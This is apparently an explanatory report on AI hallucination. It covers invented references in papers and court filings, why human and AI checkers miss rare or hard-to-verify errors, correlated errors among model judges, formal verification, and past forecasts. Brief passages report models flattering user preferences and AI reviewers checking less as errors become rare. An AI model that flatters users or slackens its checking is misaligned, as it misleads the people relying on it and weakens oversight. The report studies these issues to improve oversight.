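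Honest habits might carry over too. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, instead of on an imitation of human approval, the models still made errors, but those errors misled evaluators far less often. In the Stanford retest, six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, but models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had become stronger. It is still unclear whether models that learn to abstain on short factual questions also abstain in open-ended work.

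A small test by Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, is somewhat encouraging. He asked 29 models about his own life and checked their answers himself, so he could instantly recognize errors that a stranger would have trouble finding. The GPT-5 family and several other models made no false claims. But neither did Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model, and a model can avoid errors by saying very little. One person's biography is also too small a sample to show that models have stopped making errors about niche subjects.

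Even if a larger share of the remaining errors is hard to check, this may be harmless when the total is much smaller. In the worked example, the better model's output contained half as many hard errors as the old one's for the same work, 12 instead of 24, although the hard share of all errors rose from 25% to 63%. For someone who uses a model for a fixed task, such as summarizing the same type of report every week, the only reason to prefer the older model's more visible mistakes is that they remind people to check, since an overseer who sees almost no errors for months may stop looking.

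The concentration of errors in hard claims can help an overseer decide where to look. Skipping the easy claims would have let through 90 errors among the older model's 900, but it lets through only 6 among the better model's 600. If the time saved allowed the overseer to catch 75% of the errors in the better model's 400 hard claims instead of 20%, 21 errors would get through in total, compared with 49 when the overseer checks everything as before.

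This strategy requires knowing in advance which claims are hard. Some obviously are, such as causal explanations or judgments about the strength of a body of evidence. But in a literature review, a sentence that misreports what a trial measured can look as routine as the accurate sentences around it, so an overseer who skips routine claims will skip that one too.

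## What errors get through in courts, journals and published reports?

Many of the errors that reach courts and journals are invented references, which anyone can expose by searching for a title. By August 2025, between 2 and 19 of every 1,000 references in new academic papers probably didn't exist, depending on the collection of papers. Courts have identified more than 2,300 cases involving AI errors, typically fake citations, although the number per quarter has begun to fall. We can't learn much about harder-to-check errors from these counts, because few people look for such errors and they are difficult to prove.

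### Invented references in academic papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. ArXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds papers from peer-reviewed biomedical journals, and the researchers sampled 10% of its recent ones.

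A program extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two large indexes, finding matches for 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources, and the program retried titles it had extracted badly, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers searched for these in Google Scholar and called those they still couldn't find "unmatched".

An unmatched reference may still be real, because indexes omit some works and software garbles some titles. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, such failures made up a fairly steady share of all references. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as a baseline and attribute only the excess to language models:

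**invented share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023**

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 139 had none in 2025. The estimate would be 39 invented references per 10,000, or 0.39%, without identifying which ones were invented. The method would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. But invented references were more common in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in fields where such writing was more common, so language models are probably the main cause.

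| Collection | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Roughly one reference in | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 260 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 480 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 50 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of invented references, but almost two thirds of the monthly total comes from the peer-reviewed journals in PubMed Central, which publish many more references. The data end in August 2025, so the researchers assumed the trend continued to December and estimated 146,932 invented references for the whole year.

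That is probably an underestimate, because the check accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. An invented reference can therefore pass as real once enough authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that exist only as references in other papers. Someone who searches for one of these titles may find a listing and wrongly conclude that the paper exists.

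The method also misses real papers cited for claims they don't support. It checks only whether a paper with that title exists, so these references aren't counted in the excess. Zhao and colleagues consider this the more common problem. In the HalluHard test, most of GPT-5.2-thinking's unsupported research claims came with a valid reference. The same may not be true of published papers, whose authors have presumably read some of what they cite, but the count could easily leave out most citation errors. Measuring those errors would require reading the papers cited in articles from both before and after 2023, because people also misrepresented sources before chatbots.

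### Past moderators and editors

Invented references are spread over many papers and usually make up a small share of each paper's list, so a reviewer who looks up a few entries will probably find nothing wrong. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

The people whose papers contain invented references would often have trouble noticing a fake. Last-listed authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last-listed authors on comparable papers. Invented references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, where fewer people read the reference list.

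ArXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check references. The manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted, presumably because such references often accompany other problems. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation.

Journals caught few of the invented references in papers they published. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This excludes manuscripts that journals rejected, so peer review as a whole may stop more than 15%. Rates were lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but influence made no consistent difference among the journals in between.

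### Invented cases in court

In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin began the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI, and some in which AI use was only alleged. Such cases appeared two or three times a month before he started, according to Fortune (2026), and about five times a day by May 2026. The database listed 2,334 cases by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

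The quarterly numbers have since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Some of it is due to delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases in the six weeks after 12 October, when Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 2,184. Only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those added were older. The third-quarter figure will probably rise further, but it would have to grow by about 23% to match the first quarter's.

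In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases of AI hallucination in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. His collection, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases*).

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. This ratio isn't an error rate for AI, because many of those lawsuits involved no AI and the count includes only errors that courts noticed.

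### Has the mix of legal errors changed?

Charlotin's database classifies errors as invented material, false quotations or misrepresentations of real sources. If errors were shifting toward claims that are harder to check, misrepresentations should have become more common relative to invented cases. This table compares three batches of 50 decisions from the database, leaving out the few without a classification. One decision can appear in several columns.

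| Date of decision | Classified | Invented | False quotation | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–17 November 2025 | 49 | 39 (80%) | 15 (31%) | 21 (43%) |
| 22 April–6 May 2026 | 48 | 42 (88%) | 12 (25%) | 15 (31%) |
| 19–29 May 2026 | 48 | 42 (88%) | 14 (29%) | 28 (58%) |

By May 2026, errors had not shifted away from invented material. Across both spring batches, 45% of decisions involved a misrepresentation, almost the same as in November. Misrepresentations rose sharply between the two batches, but models can't have changed that much in a few weeks, so a change in how Charlotin found or labeled cases is a likelier explanation. The mix of errors may have changed since May, because most of the fall in the number of cases came after that.

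Some judges already think AI confabulation has changed. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026).

Courts may be finding many misrepresentations only because an invented case made them suspicious. Of the 43 spring decisions with a misrepresentation, 39 also involved invented material. Careless filers probably make both kinds of error, which would explain some of the overlap. But a judge who finds a fake case also has a reason to read the other citations closely, and has evidence that AI was involved. A misreading of a real case, by itself, looks like ordinary bad lawyering and may never enter the database. If models stop inventing cases, courts will lose that warning sign, and recorded misrepresentations could fall even if just as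 many are filed.

In a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, inaccurate descriptions of cases survived a correction, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). The defendants accused the plaintiffs of inventing quotations and legal principles in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise it and filed a corrected version the next day. That version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions, and the defendants had to object again.

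Courts are even less likely to mention other kinds of error in their decisions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A lawyer who knows the client's case might notice an unnecessary concession, but the judge has little reason to call it a hallucination, and the opposing lawyer benefits from not pointing it out.

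### Consultancies and journalism

Nobody keeps a comparable record for consultancies, but there are documented examples. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of a $440,000 report for the Australian government. The report contained several errors, and Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it (Willison, 2025). In June 2026 GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found numerous AI errors in a KPMG report about AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI*). Two examples can't establish how common such errors are, but a smaller share probably comes to light than in court, because a consultancy's client has no opposing lawyer to check the references.

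Invented quotations are harder to expose than invented references because no index lists everything a person has said. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a senior journalist, Vandermeersch, whose newsletter contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts. Vandermeersch had worked from AI summaries of reports and trusted them. Another reporter found the fabrications by searching for the quotations and asking people whether they had said them. One of those people, who wrote the Columbia Journalism Review article, could recognize the fake immediately, but an ordinary reader had no way to do so.

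### Why counts can rise while models improve

The number of errors on record depends on much more than the model's error rate:

**recorded errors = documents written with AI × AI claims per document × error rate × share the author misses × share that others find and record**

If three times as many people use AI and each takes twice as many references from it, halving the error rate still leaves three times as many errors (3 × 2 × ½).

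AI use has grown even in groups that already used it heavily. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Some users also produce more text. Authors whose papers contained invented references increased their output 1.9 times as much as comparable authors on arXiv, and 3.1 times as much on SSRN.

Many people also use weaker models than those at the top of the leaderboards. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in the court database, according to Vaquill AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the database for a Stanford center, says they depend on free or low-cost tools. Some people may get AI answers without choosing to consult a chatbot. A senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case that reportedly came from an AI answer to a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted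 in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

The database doesn't show how much of the problem comes from weak models. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about half list ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

Papers also take time to publish, so one that appeared in August 2025 could contain references that a chatbot supplied a year earlier. Almost all the references that Zhao and colleagues checked are therefore older than the models that rarely invented any in the Stanford retest. Their finding that the rate was still rising in 2025 doesn't conflict with the retest.

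People look harder for errors once they know about them. In Charlotin's database, which started in 2025, American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 for 2024 to 207 for 2025. Press coverage and referrals have brought in more cases since the database started, so part of that rise reflects better detection. Better detection can't explain the rise in invented academic references, because Zhao and colleagues applied the same check to every year.

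### Easy to check, but often unchecked

Few factual claims are easier to check than a citation. Since 2024, the nonprofit Free Law Project has offered a tool that software developers can use to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. Yet even a court may fail to catch a fake citation. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. The State*, a case in which Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. After being told that one precedent was made up, an Alabama lawyer promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

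A shift toward errors that are harder to check makes no difference to people who check nothing, because they already miss the easy ones. They benefit from any fall in the total number of errors. The shift matters to people who do check, such as an opposing lawyer who looks up every case but doesn't have time to read them all.

Invented material makes up a high share of the court database but may not account for most legal errors. Courts recognize both fake cases and misstatements of real ones, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the misstatements as trickier, so courts probably miss more of them. Suppose lawyers file 100 invented cases and 100 misstatements, and courts record half of the invented cases but only 5% of the misstatements. The record would contain 50 invented cases and 5 misstatements, so 91% of the recorded errors would be inventions. If better models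 cut the number of invented cases filed to 20 and left the misstatements unchanged, recorded errors would fall by 73%, from 55 to 15, while actual errors would fall by only 40%, from 200 to 120.

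## Can human and AI checkers keep up?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they often trust a machine's answer over their own judgment. AI checkers are faster, but they tend to accept the same false claims as the models they check. Formal proofs are an exception, because a small program can check every step of even a very long one. No program can do this for forecasts, causal judgments or claims about unpublished facts, so researchers can only estimate how many are wrong.

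### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage scans for a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets the volunteers missed rose fourfold when the share of scans containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too. This is a concern for breast cancer screening because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

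People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they decide faster that nothing is there and partly because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses when targets were rare to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms.

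A majority vote can miss more errors than a single reviewer. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one, and a majority vote did no better. Voting this way can't catch errors that most reviewers miss. If each of seven reviewers independently misses 60% of errors, at least four will miss any given error 71% of the time. All seven would miss it only 3% of the time, so the group would catch more errors by looking again whenever one member objects, although that means more false alarms.

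These experiments used images, and checking a claim often means looking something up, so the exact miss rates don't carry over to text. But suppose an overseer reads 1,000 claims from an older model that is wrong 10% of the time, then 1,000 from a newer one that is wrong 1% of the time, and that the miss rate doubles because errors have become rare:

| | Errors | Miss rate | Undetected errors | Errors caught | Claims read per error caught |
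|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 | 14 |
| Newer model | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 | 250 |

Undetected errors fall fivefold rather than tenfold. The prevalence effect can't cancel the improvement here, because even an overseer who missed all ten of the newer model's errors would let through fewer than before. The reward for checking changes most. Someone who has to read 250 claims to find one error may reasonably decide to stop. Undetected errors would also return to 30 if there were five times as many claims.

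### Trusting a wrong answer

Checkers also give too much weight to a machine's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias that researchers first described in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

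That gap combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones. A simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals shows the harm separately. Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which describes that study, adds that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. If so, a shift toward errors that are hard to check would make overseers both less able to find those errors and less inclined to look for them.

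Experts also miss most errors in AI-written text. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed short AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

Ordinary users often spot hallucinations by cues that better models no longer give. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and more than half of those had recognized them mainly by the content's poor quality. A well-written false claim lacks that cue. The survey also leaves out hallucinations that participants never noticed.

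### AI checkers and false alarms

*Hallucination to Truth* (2025) points out that an AI fact-checker can itself confabulate when it interprets a claim, searches for evidence or reaches a verdict, and that a mistake at any stage can spoil the result. The best of these systems are still quite accurate. HalluHard's judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of its decisions about content, and SourceVerify agreed with reviewers on 94% of references.

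Figures like these look worse when errors are rare. Take a checker that is right about 88% of false claims and 88% of true ones, and give it 1,000 claims:

| Claims that are false | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 108 | 45% |
| 1% | 9 | 119 | 7% |

At the lower error rate, 93% of the warnings are false alarms, and a person who sees many false alarms may start to ignore all the warnings. Still, checking the 128 or so flagged claims would find nine of the ten errors with much less work than checking all 1,000 claims. A checker that was right 99% of the time would raise only one false alarm for every error it caught.

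AI critics can be much more precise when someone can test what they report. Anthropic says security firms and its own staff assessed 1,752 serious flaws that its Mythos Preview model reported in open-source software, and found that 90.6% were real. Testers can often confirm a software flaw by triggering it, but they can't confirm a misreading of a clinical trial that way. The figure also doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed.

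A checker with no source to consult depends on its own memory. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models that reason step by step can detect their own false claims if they have learned enough about the subject. Such models are therefore least useful for checking rare facts, which models are most likely to get wrong. Search helps only partly. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested models on more than 42,000 examples of altered texts and agents' activity logs. The models were moderately good at detecting factual errors but much worse at locating and correcting them, and neither explicit reasoning nor outside knowledge closed the gap.

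*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges of clinical notes were worse at noticing omissions than at catching errors in what a note contained. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and more votes per note, but none made the judgments of individual notes reliable. Missed omissions matter for unsupported synthesis, where every sentence may be true but the model has left out a contrary trial.

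AI reviewers also have to decide how much to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs on companies' quarterly results and could look up individual lines in the original accounts. When it could look up only one line, it caught a third of the planted errors and chose the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more if errors were common and less if they were rare. This is sensible when effort is limited, but it means that AI reviewers, like people, may check less carefully as the work they review gets better.

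### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

An obvious remedy is to ask a second model. This works well if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

**share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, 2.1% would get past both, more than four times as many. If the weaker checker accepted every false claim that the better one accepted,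 the figure would be 5%, the same as using the better checker alone.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect, and Gorbett and colleagues found that each checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. They tested 15 open models, in part with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

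Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

**effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)**

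For k = 9 models, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more similar models could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

On 319 of the 1,000 items, all nine models gave the same answer, and they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity is still a useful sign that an answer is right, since the panel's majority was right on only 72% of all items. But those items included many on which people disagree, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

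*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on questions with firmer answers. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These are the results of majority voting in both studies:

| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
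| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Comparing voting with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. But for 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, and the vote often failed to select it.

AI checkers may share more errors as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Some of this agreement is unavoidable in multiple-choice tests, because the questions that good models still miss tend to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Forecasts have neither, yet *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions,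 compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, consulting all three models is equivalent to getting about 1.2 independent opinions.

On rare facts, by contrast, models from different companies seldom give the same wrong answer. Li took obscure questions that two models had both answered incorrectly and counted how often their answers matched. Closely related models often matched; GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro, for example, did so on 56% of such questions. For pairs of models from different companies, the median was zero and the average 2%. A question about a founding year has hundreds of possible wrong answers, and nothing makes independently trained models give the same one.

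So if models from two companies independently give the same obscure date, it is probably right. The second model should answer without seeing the first one's answer. Gorbett and colleagues found that models are biased toward saying yes, so a model asked to confirm a date may simply agree. Agreement is much weaker evidence on a common misconception or a question of judgment, where models tend to give the same wrong answer.

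Some of Li's comparisons rest on only about a dozen questions. One exception was Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which shared 36% to 50% of its wrong answers with models from four other developers, possibly because Baidu trained it on text that other models had written. If more developers do that, agreement between models could become weaker evidence for rare facts too.

### What a formal proof can settle

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can check mathematical proofs without sharing the models' errors. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the kernel rejects any step a model makes up and the model has to try again.

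Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and experts needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a version in Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, that Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely by itself. Nobody will read all of it, but a reader who trusts Lean's kernel only has to confirm that the final statement and the definitions it uses correctly express Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

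The same approach works for software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, but cover only the inputs they try. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), although such verification used to take experts years.

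These proofs apply to a model of one type of chip running one thread at a time. The checker can confirm only the property that someone wrote down, so a library that returned the wrong number without crashing could still pass.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a formal specification that doesn't capture what a program should do. The program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. The verifier therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

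They then measured how often verified programs had a meaningful link to a specification. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun another team's published method, which writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% stated no condition at all about the output, and only 1.9% referred to a condition defined in a separate specification. A program without such a reference isn't necessarily wrong. The original method wasn't designed to prove that outputs are correct, though someone who saw only the 99.1% could easily think it was.

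Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to its specification, but 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of problems. Some of the specifications presumably didn't capture what the problem asked for. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying what to prove. Errors in a specification are harder to detect automatically than errors in a proof, but the overall gain is still large because carefully reading a one-page specification is far easier than checking a million lines of proof.

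### Claims without a test

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, notes that verifying a property requires having a property to verify. Most of what people ask language models can't be stated that way, and the obstacles differ:

- **Forecasts.** Nobody can check in 2026 whether a drug will win approval by 2029. A reader can check the facts behind the forecast, but they don't determine the outcome.
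- **Causal judgments.** If a model blames a company's decline on a merger, nobody can rerun the decade without the merger. Randomized trials can test some causal claims, but not those about single events.
- **Private and unpublished facts.** Someone who attended a meeting can check a model's account of it in seconds, but an outsider may have no way to check it at all.

Scientists face the first two problems every day. *AI in Science*, a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, found that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. They also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. For example, a laboratory may need months to test just one of the hundred drug targets an AI system can propose in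 an afternoon.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validation the biggest question that AI agents raise for science policy, and asks how to sustain peer review. Reviewers already let most invented references through, even though those take seconds to check. They are unlikely to do better with large numbers of plausible hypotheses unless funders pay for more replication and testing.

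### Estimating errors that nobody can see

Researchers can still learn something about the error rate when they can't check each claim, and they have four main ways to do it.

The first is to plant errors. An editor secretly adds false claims to a report, counts how many the reviewer finds, and uses the result to estimate the real errors:

**real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found**

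Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and nine real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were probably about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which six remain. But if the reviewer finds only 30% of real errors, there were about 30 and 21 remain, and the editor would see the same results. Planted errors also can't reveal a type of mistake that nobody thought to plant. They have limitations as a way to keep checkers alert, too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did no better than having a second person read each scan.

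In a method researchers call sandwiching, people who don't know a field judge a model's answers, using whatever tools or AI help they would normally have, and experts in the field then grade their judgments. For example, lay readers could mark the claims they doubt in a model's medical literature review, and specialists could check every claim in it. The results would show which errors lay readers miss, and whether an AI assistant helps them or just makes them more confident. They would also be a good test of whether errors are shifting toward claims that are harder to check. But sandwiching works only where experts know the answer, so the results may not carry over to research questions that nobody has settled.

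Forecasts and predictions of unpublished results can be checked once the outcomes are known. A researcher can ask a model to predict the result of an experiment before running it, or collect hundreds of dated forecasts and wait for the events to be decided. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 independent events and only 75 happen, it is clearly overconfident, since chance alone would usually move the count by only about three. One failed forecast proves very little. The questions must also be new to the model, because its training data may contain the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* repeated its analysis without 154 of its 568 questions to guard against this.

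The main drawback is delay, because by the time a three-year forecast resolves, developers will have replaced the model that made it. A correct forecast also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, so this method is little help in checking causal judgments.

Consistency tests give results immediately. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a tester can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, so they accept the same false claim at least as often as this happens. Forecasts can be tested the same way. A model that gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing must be wrong about at least one.

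The test can't detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models share errors on ten of 100 pairs but contradict themselves on only six of those, so the other four look like agreement on the truth. In their experiments, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared in their written verdicts, and as few as 5% for some probes. Repeated questioning can also miss consistent errors, because semantic entropy is lower for false claims that follow from earlier ones. Training a model to be more consistent can therefore make its errors harder to detect without correcting them.

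## How have past forecasts about hallucination turned out?

Most forecasters who set a date for solving hallucination were too optimistic. Those who called it unfixable were right that it would persist, but they rarely said how much. The best forecasts came from researchers who predicted which methods would help, though very few people predicted which errors would remain.

### Deadlines that have passed

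In New Delhi in June 2023, a professor worried about recipes with invented ingredients asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about hallucinations. Altman said OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years" (Fortune, 2023). He also said, "at that point we won't still talk about these" (Inquirer Technology, *AI hallucination problem*).

Altman's deadline was June 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, which was no more reliable than its predecessors. GPT-5 then cut the share of false claims in ChatGPT by almost two thirds, but it came out in August, two months late. OpenAI's comparison also didn't include the GPT-4 of 2023, so we can't measure the whole improvement since Altman made his forecast. He was roughly right about the improvement but wrong that people would stop talking about the problem, as Damien Charlotin had only just started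 his database of court cases involving AI hallucinations.

Also in June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied "Bet?" on X. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, said he had already offered to bet $25,000 and had heard nothing back. According to Marcus, Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that is still wrong 20% of the time (Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*).

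The forecast was wrong in the ordinary sense of its words, but under the 20% definition the result depends on the test. With browsing available, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims in ChatGPT were false, so a model from 2024 had already passed. But 20.6% of its responses contained a major error, so it narrowly failed by that measure. Even GPT-5 gave wrong answers about 40% of the time when answering SimpleQA from memory. Suleyman later made a much safer prediction in *Agents of action*, saying only that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate".

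A former Google researcher gave a shorter deadline in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024). That deadline passed in April 2025, the month o3 came out. Someone could still defend the forecast by saying that hallucinations had become solvable by then but hadn't yet been solved, and no benchmark could disprove that.

Crovitz also forecast that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024. He reasoned that AI companies earn money from businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information. Developers did have that incentive, but they also wanted high accuracy scores, which guessing can raise. His forecast is nearly impossible to judge, because almost any improvement counts as a beginning.

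### Two questions with numbers

Metaculus, a forecasting site that scores its users, opened two more precise questions on 12 June 2023. One of them, *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), asked when an OpenAI model would significantly improve on GPT-4's factual accuracy, which seems to have meant roughly halving its hallucinations. Forecasters predicted 16 November 2024. The question resolved to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, so the improvement came six months earlier than they expected.

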